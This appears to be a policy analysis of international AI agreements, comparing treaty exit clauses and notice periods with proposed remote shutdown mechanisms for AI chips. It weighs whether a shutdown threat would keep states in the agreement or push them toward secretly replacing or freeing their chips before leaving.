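# Remote shutdown of AI chips and the choice between open treaty withdrawal and secret cheating

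## How states leave treaties and how AI chips could be disabled remotely

Remote shutdown of AI chips is a proposed way to enforce an international agreement on artificial intelligence. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and researchers have outlined several ways for someone other than the owner to disable those chips remotely. If members of an agreement could disable one another's chips, they could do so when a member broke the rules, but also when a member only decided to leave, even though most treaties allow withdrawal.

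A state that joined such an agreement might want to leave a few years later. If the exit clause, the treaty article that lets a member leave lawfully, requires twelve months' notice, the treaty still binds the state for that year. It must admit inspectors, keep to the limits on AI training and leave its chips under the other members' control. But those members could disable the chips the day they receive notice, leaving the state without the computing power or the right to replace it for its last year of membership. A government that foresees this could instead secretly replace its chips or free them from the other members' control. It could then give notice once those members can no longer disable its computing power, or never give notice at all.

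A controlled chip is an AI chip that other parties can monitor, restrict or disable under an agreement. Open withdrawal means leaving by the exit clause and giving notice before any forbidden act. Secret exit means removing or replacing controlled chips, or freeing them from their controls, while still a member and before giving notice.

Twelve months is a realistic notice period for leaving a treaty. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer found in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that exit clauses most often require twelve or six months' notice. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that governs how treaties work, also sets a default of twelve months when a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause.

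### Exit clauses

Most modern treaties contain exit clauses, which Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, described as a "lawful, public mechanism" by which a state ends its obligations. Both adjectives matter for the chip problem. Because exit is lawful, a state that follows the procedure does not breach the treaty, so the other members cannot impose the treaty's sanctions on it for leaving and gain no right to suspend their own obligations in response. Because exit is public, the state must tell the other members that it intends to leave, but it does not need their consent.

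States that cheat usually hide it, and monitoring between states is often weak, so Helfer asks why a government would leave a treaty openly when it could probably cheat without being caught. Part of the answer is reputation. A government that announces its departure and accepts scrutiny shows some respect for the rules, so its standing as a law-abiding state should suffer relatively little, though leaving a large package of commitments can do more lasting damage than breaking a single one. Shutting down a state's AI chips on the day it gives notice would change this comparison by attaching a heavy penalty to open withdrawal.

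Exit clauses also affect what states will promise. Helfer compares them to an insurance policy, because a government that can leave if the agreement turns out badly may accept deeper commitments at the start. A strict clause discourages states that aren't serious about complying from joining, while a loose one lets states leave when they would otherwise become habitual violators. Negotiators of an AI agreement would want both effects, but they would have to trade one off against the other.

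States rarely use withdrawal clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. All of these withdrawals were from just 191 agreements, or 3.5 per cent of the total.

Some treaties, especially security treaties, have no exit clause. In a random sample of 142 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in 2010, 60 per cent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The Vienna Convention presumes that a state may not leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. While the convention was being drafted, the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock proposed listing disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely. The drafters did not adopt the list, and lawyers still argue about which treaties carry an implied right to leave. An AI agreement without an exit clause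 would raise the same dispute, and a member that wanted to leave might have no lawful way to do so.

### Notice rules in four treaties

Four treaties set notice periods for withdrawal ranging from about three months to a year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) confines nuclear weapons to the five states that had tested one before 1967. Its Article X allows withdrawal on three months' notice, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same clause with a period of 90 days, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Duration and Withdrawal*. The Outer Space Treaty, which among other things bans nuclear weapons in orbit, requires a year's notice, according to *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. The Intermediate-Range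 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles, required six months, according to NTI's *INF Treaty Text*. It ceased to be in force on 2 August 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Elimination of Their Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles*.

| Treaty | Notice period | Who must receive notice | Must the state give reasons? |
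|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary (the keeper of the official text) and the UN Security Council | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | The depositary governments | No |
| INF Treaty (ended 2019) | 6 months | The other party | Yes |

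The three treaties that deal only with weapons have the shorter notice periods, presumably because a state that believes its survival is at stake will not agree to wait a year. All three also let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and its notice must include a statement of those events.

Most exit clauses don't require a state to justify leaving, and the typical notice is a stylised letter of two or three paragraphs. Where a duty to explain does exist, it is weaker than it looks. As Helfer points out, arms control treaties generally let the departing state judge for itself whether the extraordinary events have occurred. The other members can dispute its statement but can't veto the withdrawal.

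### What notice gives the other members

The most immediate benefit of a notice period is time to negotiate. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke its notice at any point before it takes effect, so it can use the notice as a bargaining move. The United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, partly to force changes in how they worked, and later rejoined both. Notice can also put pressure on the side that receives it. When the INF Treaty ended, a NATO statement quoted by the US Department of War described the six months since the American notice as "a final opportunity" for Russia to return to compliance, but Russia did not do so.

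A notice period also keeps inspections going for a while, if the treaty provides for them. A party that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT must still give international inspectors access to its nuclear material for the remaining three months. But the INF Treaty gave each side inspection rights for only thirteen years after it entered into force. Those rights had expired long before 2019, so the final six months were a period of talks without inspectors. An AI agreement would have to continue inspections until the last day for its notice period to have much value as a warning.

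The notice period also gives the remaining members time to prepare. Those that gave up some capability on the understanding that everyone else would too can decide whether to rebuild it. For AI, this might mean restarting training programmes, tightening security around existing models or finding new chip supplies. Three months would be short for most of that. A year would be more comfortable, but it would also give the departing state longer to make its own lawful plans.

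Finally, the exit clause's notice requirement lets the other members distinguish leaving from cheating without having to guess at motives. If inspectors find that several thousand chips have disappeared from a data centre and the state has not given notice of withdrawal, the other members can treat the disappearance as a possible violation. A state that has given notice and still has all its chips in place is disagreeing with the other members, which calls for a different response.

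### Breaches before withdrawal takes effect

All parties to a treaty, including one that has given notice of withdrawal, remain fully bound by it through the notice period, as Helfer explains in the 2012 chapter. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention then releases the departing state from future performance but does not affect legal situations that arose earlier, so the state remains responsible for breaches it committed before or during the notice period. Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, lists this continuing responsibility alongside duties to act in good faith and to give reasonable notice.

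Moving controlled chips to an undeclared site in May would be a breach despite the 1 March letter. Moving them in January would also be a breach, and the later letter would not undo that breach. The state also cannot shorten the wait by announcing that it is leaving at once. An attempt to leave that ignores the treaty's conditions has no legal effect, and a state that stops complying after such an attempt remains a party in breach.

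States do not always follow the rule. The United States purported to leave an optional protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, although the Vienna Convention's default called for a year's notice. Courts and commissions sometimes hold states to their earlier obligations. For example, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its jurisdiction over complaints about what Trinidad and Tobago had done before its withdrawal from the regional human rights convention took effect. But a government that expects to gain a decisive lead in AI may not worry much about being found responsible later.

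Members that can disable the chips remotely must also keep performing the treaty during the notice period, which would presumably include letting the departing state's chips run within the agreed limits. Disabling the chips because a state had given notice would penalise a lawful act, so these members would need express authority for it in the treaty. Negotiators could include that authority, since states are free to attach any conditions to withdrawal that they can agree on. At least one published draft of an agreement on superintelligence has its own withdrawal article.

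### Three forms of remote shutdown

One way to disable a chip remotely is to send it a direct command to shut down, which works only if the signal arrives. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to reach chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A state hiding chips would create these conditions. A direct command is far more dependable when someone other than the user operates the machines, as when a cloud company suspends a customer's account.

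A data centre can also be shut down by cutting its electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an emergency shutdown in which the operator disconnects the site from its main and backup supplies, and other parties confirm this from its power draw or perhaps from thermal imaging. Because this needs the cooperation of whoever controls the building, it could help a state prove that it has shut a data centre down but would do little to stop a state that refuses.

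The second form, the operating licence, avoids the delivery problem because the chip runs only while it holds a signed, time-limited permission. The controlling parties disable the chip by not renewing the permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another.

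In Petrie's design, the chip contains thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, that each control an essential piece of its logic. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser. The authoriser signs a licence valid for that number alone, so nobody can reuse an old one. If the signature is valid, the block adds to a stored usage allowance. Every authorised operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero the block halts the logic it controls. The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip powers on, so the chip needs a new licence after every restart. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

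How soon a refusal disables the chips depends on the length of the licence. Petrie gives examples of daily and monthly licences. With a daily licence, the state that sent its letter on 1 March could lose the use of its chips on 2 March. With a monthly licence, it would have until the end of the month at most. A licence that ran for the full twelve months would keep the chips working until the withdrawal took effect.

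Whose signatures the chip needs matters just as much. If it requires valid signatures from *k* out of *n* states, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop it. One hostile government can therefore disable the chip if all *n* must sign, while every government in the group has to refuse if any single signature is enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests the single-signature arrangement as a protection against abuse, since it effectively requires consensus before anyone loses their chips. But under this arrangement, a state that held one of the keys could leave the treaty and keep signing for its own chips, so the other states could not carry out a threat to disable them.

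The third form works through rule updates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and proves how the chip is used or enforces rules on it. The processor accepts new rules only if the right parties have signed them. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a small set of major states or blocs must all sign. Each update expires after a limited time, for example three months. If no new update arrives in time, the chip locks down or falls back to stricter rules.

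The expiry date is meant to keep every chip on the current rules, and the shutdown power is a side effect. An operating licence can single out particular devices, but a missing update stops every chip that was waiting for it, including those of the state that refused to sign. Aarne and Petrie are most worried about a state that has already found a way round the mechanism on its own chips. It could then disable everyone else's by withholding its signature, so in this design the departing state may be the one able to threaten a shutdown. As a remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the signatories, or possibly just one, extend the life of the existing rules.

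If a majority decided whether to grant an extension, any two of three blocs could refuse it and make demands of the third. A coalition could also write an update that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country, if members adopted new rules by vote without giving each major state a veto.

### What exists in late 2026

Cutting off rented computing power is the only one of these measures in ordinary use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted twenty mechanisms by engineering maturity and rated cloud access control as deployable now, but it does not affect chips that a state runs in its own buildings. Ansari put built-in off-switches and remote disablement in the category "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

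The components of a remote shutdown system are more developed than the system as a whole. The H100 has cryptographic keys fused in at manufacture, checks that its firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) carries a valid signature, and can produce evidence of its configuration for remote verification. Intel has sold processor features under licence through Intel On Demand. Ansari notes that researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, compared it with their own scheme, in which an AI chip would drop to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence ran out. However, a treaty lock would have to withstand a government with physical possession of the chips and several years to work on them, while a commercial lock only has to deter paying customers. The operating licence that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 faces the same obstacle. Axios'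 *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it may be possible to modify the firmware of existing chips so that they need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. This would be quicker than waiting for new hardware, but it would need the chipmaker's help and would be easier to defeat physically. For a mechanism built into the chip's hardware, they estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, that period would end between summer 2030 and late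 2034. The estimate assumes that companies keep replacing chips at the pace of the mid-2020s. If they slowed down, the transition would take longer.

Monitoring of AI chips has expanded in the past year. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, now requires certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December. The providers must run the company's Fleet Intelligence software and accept on-site checks, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. These measures don't let anyone turn a chip off. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they create single points of failure. Its location-tracking software for data centre chips had no kill switch at launch, Mujtaba reported in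 *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*.

In November 2026, the US Congress was considering including the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The act would require a mechanism to track the location of advanced chips. The industry's trade association had called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a passage under which the act may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

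No binding international agreement on AI contains a remote shutdown in any of these forms. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to give others that much leverage over them. This view remains untested in diplomacy. In April 2026, Ansari described international proposals for governing computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. The closest plans, such as a "Global Compute Pause Button" with licensed chips and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, come from researchers.

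## The case that a shutdown threat keeps states in the agreement

The argument for a shutdown threat starts from the worry that a state could join an AI agreement, build up its chips while the other members hold back, lawfully withdraw by giving notice, and start racing the day the notice period ends. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address this danger in several places in their full draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large-scale AI training. Members could keep their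 chips and use them to run existing AI systems.

A state that left the agreement with its data centres intact could quickly gain the forbidden capability, a move called breakout. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 Nvidia H100s would need about two years to perform that many. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours and could finish a run a hundred times larger in twelve days.

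Even a short period of unrestricted training could change which country leads. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. One withdrawal might also lead to others, because members that had meant to stay would have to decide whether to let the departing state race alone. For these reasons, Scher and colleagues conclude that their agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal".

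Some barriers apply long before a state gives notice. Chips usually last only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer, so Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about a state that joins, builds its own chip industry and then withdraws. Under the draft, a member can buy chipmaking equipment only if every member of the Executive Council agrees, after considering the risk that the buyer will withdraw. The Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can also cap annual production of AI chips to prevent members from stockpiling them for use after leaving.

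### What Article XV requires of a departing state

The draft's exit clause, Article XV, opens with the same "extraordinary events" test as the NPT. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections.

The rest of the article is much more demanding. During the notice period, the state must help the other members certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move every covered chip cluster out of its territory, to a place under control approved by the Executive Council, or make the chips permanently inoperable under supervision. It must do the same with advanced chipmaking equipment. A covered cluster is any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they readily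 found in past withdrawal clauses.

A state may leave the agreement if it gives up its AI hardware. A government that objects to the inspections, or to the power of the United States and China on the Council, could still leave, but it would lose most of its AI industry. If a government wants to leave in order to race to develop AI, it would gain almost nothing by following the withdrawal procedure.

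The weak point is that the departing state has to carry out the removal itself, and Article XV sets no timetable for it within the twelve months. The state that sent its letter on 1 March could admit inspectors until the following January and then refuse to hand anything over.

Article XII of the draft addresses such a refusal by authorising what it calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, any member may take necessary and proportionate steps to stop it. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the work through cyber operations, seize chips or destroy them by military force. A member that does this must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop,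 and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

Under Article XV, withdrawal does not end this exposure. Members promise not to treat a justified protective action as aggression or to retaliate for it, but a state that has left would no longer be bound by that promise. MIRI's *Summary* lists orderly withdrawal among the ways the draft is supposed to avert military conflict, and a state that gives up its chips under supervision would leave the others with much less reason to attack.

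The threat of force is less convincing against a nuclear power. Few governments would expect the United States or China to bomb the other's data centres over a disputed withdrawal. Sanctions have a mixed record. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea withdrew from the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. A remote shutdown appeals to supporters because it would disable the chips without an attack or the departing state's help.

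### Kill switches, shared licences and foreign data centres

In their notes on Article XV, Scher and colleagues describe three ways for members to make withdrawal harder. One is for American and Chinese officials to install mutual kill switches in their covered clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's. A shutdown would be fast and would not need anyone else's consent. But neither country could undo a shutdown it had ordered by mistake, or one that had persuaded the other to stay.

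Another proposal is a licensing system in which all new AI chips have hardware locks and need approval from several parties to keep running. If a country withdrew, the others would stop approving its licences, but they could resume if it revoked its notice of withdrawal. Older chips would have no locks, so a departing state could keep using them.

Members could also place key AI infrastructure in third countries, where the host government could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. This needs no new technology, because the host controls the building. But a major power would have to let another country hold a large part of its AI capacity and trust that country not to misuse its control.

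Article XV includes none of these options. Scher and colleagues write that their draft "sticks to minimal deterrence methods", though they note that other methods are available or could become available with some technological investment.

Remote shutdown appears in a different article, VII(1)(d), which lists methods that inspectors may use to check how members use their chips. The list includes "remote deactivation capabilities" that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it cannot verify compliance. Notice of withdrawal alone does not trigger this power. If the state that sent its letter on 1 March continued to admit inspectors and kept its chips within the limits, the Council would have no grounds under Article VII to disable them, but it would have grounds if the state expelled the inspectors in April.

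The Council's voting rule further limits this power, because proactive decisions need consensus. If disabling a member's chips counts as a proactive decision, the United States and China could each veto a shutdown of their own chips. Article VII would then work mainly against smaller members, unlike a mutual kill switch, which would work against the two countries whose withdrawal matters most. The Council would also have to wait for better hardware before it could use this power. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and they expect members to rely on on-site inspectors, or to keep the chips switched off, until the technology matures.

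### Rules that a departing state cannot rewrite

Aarne and Petrie describe a way to restrain a departing state while its chips are still running. In what they call a ruleset-based agreement, most AI chips would carry flexHEG processors that automatically enforce a common set of rules. For example, a chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed particular safety checks.

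A state's chips would still be restricted by the same rules on the day it left such an agreement. The government could expel inspectors and stop signing updates, but it could not change the rules without the other members' signatures. It therefore could not suddenly switch its existing data centres to forbidden training, as it could within hours under an agreement that relied only on monitoring.

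A state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by making chips without the processor. But it would have to make and install many of them before it had much unrestricted computing power, which would give the other states time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members might spread out the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make AI chips alone. They observed in 2025 that no single country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced AI chips.

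Durable rules could also reassure states that are falling behind. A country that is militarily strong but losing ground in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one. If the rules cannot change without its signature, it keeps some say over AI development for as long as the chips remain in use, so it has less reason to act early.

Operating licences could give lagging states a cruder form of the same protection. In the simplest version of what Aarne and Petrie call a mutual veto, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing licences. They don't expect blocs to do this regularly, and think the power would mainly give a lagging state leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. They compare the arrangement to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, in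 which rivals preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Refusing a licence would have a similar effect with less risk of starting a war.

Rules in a chip can only cover what a program can detect. Whether a computation is harmful often depends on how someone later uses the result, which the chip can't detect. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a compromise in which some kinds of particularly dangerous training would be prohibited outright, and states would be expected to share safety test results for other powerful models. The prohibitions would continue to work after a state withdrew, but the sharing would depend on a government that had just left the agreement.

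### How the threat would discourage racing

If a shutdown works as its supporters hope, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a member leaves, the others disable its controlled chips or let their licences run out.
2. The member then has too little computing power to train more advanced AI. Leaving gains it nothing in the race and costs it the AI services it was already running.
3. Because every member knows this, none has to fear that another will leave suddenly and pull ahead before the rest can respond.
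4. Without that fear, members have no need to prepare for a race by stockpiling chips or keeping training teams ready, and no reason to leave first.

The last two steps matter most, because governments may race out of fear even when none of them wants to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a possible future in which the American and Chinese governments would both prefer to stop developing more advanced AI, but each worries that the other will continue. A shutdown threat addresses this worry. Its main value would be to reassure members that never intend to leave, and if it worked well, they would never have to use it.

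Strategists call this deterrence by denial. It aims to convince a government that a plan will fail, whereas sanctions and other punishments leave the plan possible but make its consequences worse. North Korea endured sanctions and still got nuclear weapons, but a state whose chips had stopped would suffer losses without gaining advanced AI. Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify gathering chips into a limited number of known facilities, where other members could more easily disable them.

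The strongest version of the case also covers secret cheating. A chip that needs a licence to operate needs it wherever it is, so a government gains little by moving licensed chips to a hidden site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes licences partly to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful. Aarne and Petrie apply the idea to what they call the missing chips problem, in which a government claims to have lost chips that it has really diverted. The other members could deny licences to the missing chips without having to prove that the government was lying, and if the loss was genuine, this would help restore confidence.

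Finke calls an arrangement in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure a "more favorable scenario", but cautiously assumes that no such arrangement exists. Without one, the great powers would have only minor material reasons to comply, and a violation would mainly damage their reputation. Finke still recommends letting members withdraw in case a state outside the agreement starts to catch up. They would have to give four months' notice, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. With so little warning, the remaining members would benefit even more from being able to shut down the departing state's chips.

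### What has to be true for the threat to work

The departing state has to believe that the others will carry out the threat. Licences make the threat more believable because the other members only have to stop signing them, which is easier than ordering sabotage. But a shutdown would also hurt companies and customers in the countries that imposed it, and with mutual kill switches the target could retaliate by shutting off their chips. The arrangement must also prevent the departing state from approving its own licences or vetoing the shutdown. Ansari found that researchers had proposed sharing the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions, but that nobody had designed such a system in detail.

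The chips also have to resist attempts to disable the shutdown mechanism, which Scher (2025) described as a major security problem in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* The draft treaty relies on a 2024 estimate that the ideal safeguards would take two to five years to develop, but that estimate is for governments that tamper in secret and face serious consequences if caught. A state that had openly left the treaty would have less to hide and could assign as many engineers as it liked to the problem, so safeguards built against secret tampering might not be strong enough.

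A lock that eventually fails can still be useful. If freeing the chips took a year, the other members would have that time to restart their own programmes or negotiate. A software flaw would be far more serious than a slow physical attack, since a state might use it to free many chips at once.

Finally, the departing state must have no quick substitute for the chips it loses. More efficient training methods could be one. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, work that took 100,000 chips would take about 400, so a much smaller hidden stock would be enough. The draft restricts research into better training methods largely for this reason.

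New chips are the more obvious substitute for those shut down. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Most states that lost their chips would struggle to replace them without help from other members. China, however, has an emerging supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. A shutdown threat would therefore give China less reason to stay than it would give a member that imports all its chips, although China is one of the two countries the agreement most needs to keep.

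## The case that a shutdown threat drives exit into secrecy

The case against a shutdown threat is that it would lead some states to secretly replace their chips, or free them from remote shutdown, before leaving the treaty. Without the threat, these states would have left openly, and the other members would have had the warning that the exit clause is meant to provide.

### Why a state would prepare first

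When a state gives notice, the other members learn that it wants to leave, and they still control all its chips. The state that sent its letter on 1 March will be exposed in this way for twelve months. A shorter notice period would not help much. The four months that Finke recommends would cut the exposure by two-thirds, but if the chips run on daily licences, the other members need only one day to shut them down. Negotiators may want a long notice period anyway. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites a finding by Koremenos and Nau that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when they address an enforcement problem, as an AI agreement would.

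A state that prepares in secret avoids this exposure unless somebody notices, and its preparations also weaken the threat. If it has already replaced half its computing power with chips that nobody else controls, a shutdown on 2 March does it about half as much harm. The members wanted to discourage leaving, but their threat discourages announcing a withdrawal more than it discourages preparing for one in secret.

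A chip that needs an operating licence will stop working in a hidden warehouse too, so a state preparing to cheat has to do more than move its chips there. According to Aarne and Petrie, it could corrupt the manufacturing process, tamper with chips inside a declared data centre, or divert them to a secret site and tamper with them there. It could also make powerful chips without the secure processor, or stockpile chips that never had one. One compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the controlled system, but evading the rules on training would take a large number. The expense alone probably wouldn't stop a major power, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

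The argument applies only to a government that still wants to leave despite the threat, perhaps because it thinks a state outside the agreement is catching up. By preparing before it leaves, such a government keeps most of the gain from leaving and avoids most of the loss.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a similar weakness in its discussion of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power against them. One suggestion is to place valuable American assets with a third party, which would keep them if the United States broke its word. But if the assets were returned on a fixed schedule, the United States could wait until it had them back and then attack. The paper's remedy is to house American chips abroad indefinitely and let the United States use them remotely. A shutdown threat also puts a state's chips at risk, but the state can escape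 the threat without waiting for anything to be returned if it has enough other chips to do without the ones at risk.

### What the other members lose

If a state exits secretly, the other members cannot respond until they discover the exit, and by then the state may have trained a model the agreement forbids.

Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of why this head start matters. Two rival powers are in an agreement, and each can keep to it or secretly break it. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, both race. Neither has a reason to cheat if

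*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1.

*U*(*W*) is the value of winning the race, measured against a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. *P*(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *P*(*W*|*D*) is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to about 56 per cent.

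The longer a violation goes unnoticed, the higher *P*(*W*|*D*) becomes. Aarne and Petrie think it plausible that verification with flexHEG processors would catch violations quickly enough to keep it low. But locks on chips can raise it again, because if a state has secretly learned to defeat them, its rivals' chips are still restricted and they can't respond at once. In an agreement that relies on monitoring alone, rivals could abandon the limits as soon as they discovered the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect monitoring to be more stable, provided that it can deal with the underlying risks. However, monitoring leaves every member with a large amount of unrestricted computing power, so a collapse could set off a very fast race.

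The model does not include lawful withdrawal, so a state can leave the treaty only by cheating. The model therefore cannot show whether a shutdown threat would lead a state to leave the treaty secretly instead of withdrawing openly.

### How close published work comes

No published author appears to make the whole argument that a remote shutdown threat would lead states to cheat secretly on an AI agreement instead of withdrawing openly. Helfer comes closest, though he writes about treaties in general. He argues that if exit is too onerous, states may not reach an agreement, or the exit rules may "trigger widespread treaty violations" when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

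His chapter also describes two cases in which states could use a lawful way out or avoid it. In one, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) let a government temporarily raise barriers to protect an injured industry, but the government was supposed to compensate the countries affected or accept retaliation. Governments used this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They also persuaded one another to limit exports "voluntarily", and these informal deals were often more common than formal use of the clause. The parallel with secret cheating is loose, because the deals were hardly secret and the use of compensation and retaliation declined over time. But it does show governments going around a lawful procedure that put a burden on those who used it.

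The second case concerns human rights treaties that let governments suspend some rights in an emergency if they notify the other parties. A study of the years 1976 to 2007, which Helfer co-wrote, found that stable democracies with strong courts and voters who could remove the government were the most likely to use this option. Where courts were weak or leaders were hard to vote out, governments had little need to suspend rights formally, since nobody was likely to hold them accountable for violations. This suggests that governments use the open procedure when they expect to be held accountable for breaking the rules quietly. An AI agreement would have to create that accountability through detection and penalties, because a government replacing chips in secret might face no pressure from its own courts or voters.

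Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most policies, so they will want a plausible way to leave. But Finke also thinks violations would be easier if members had no hardware that could halt one another's AI development. A shutdown system would therefore make violations harder but give states more reason to attempt them.

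*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that early agreements against secret AI projects may be critical, because without them countries may not trust each other enough to set up a coordinated off-switch. One of its examples is an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

A small model can show when a state would withdraw from the treaty openly and when it would cheat in secret. The numbers are invented for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter.

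| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | Net gain from leaving | 50 |
| *L* | Loss if the others disable all the state's chips | 100 |
| *q* | Chance that the others use the switch | 0 to 1 |
| *f* | Share of its chips that the state replaces in secret | 0.8 |
| *d* | Chance that the others detect the replacement | 0.2 or 0.1 |
| *P* | Penalty for cheating | 50 |
| *K* | Cost of concealment | 5 |

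The state has three choices, with these expected payoffs:

- Staying: 0
- Open withdrawal: *G* − *qL*
- Secret exit: (1 − *d*)(*G* − *q*(1 − *f*)*L*) − *d*(*qL* + *P*) − *K*

If the state leaves secretly and nobody detects it, the state gets the full gain from leaving, and a shutdown can disable only the chips it has not replaced. If the others detect the replacement, the state gains nothing, risks losing all its computing power and incurs the penalty. In both cases, it has to spend resources on concealment.

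Subtracting the payoff of open withdrawal from that of secret exit shows that secrecy is better when

(1 − *d*)*fqL* > *d*(*G* + *P*) + *K*.

The left side is the shutdown loss that the state can expect to avoid by preparing. The right side is the disadvantage of secrecy, which is the risk of losing the gain and being penalized, plus the burden of concealment. A stronger threat raises only the left side.

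| Chance of shutdown (*q*) | Open withdrawal | Secret exit, *d* = 0.2 | Best choice, *d* = 0.2 | Secret exit, *d* = 0.1 | Best choice, *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | Leave openly | 35 | Leave openly |
| 0.3 | 20 | 14.2 | Leave openly | 26.6 | Leave secretly |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7 | Leave secretly | 21 | Leave secretly |
| 0.6 | −10 | 3.4 | Leave secretly | 18.2 | Leave secretly |
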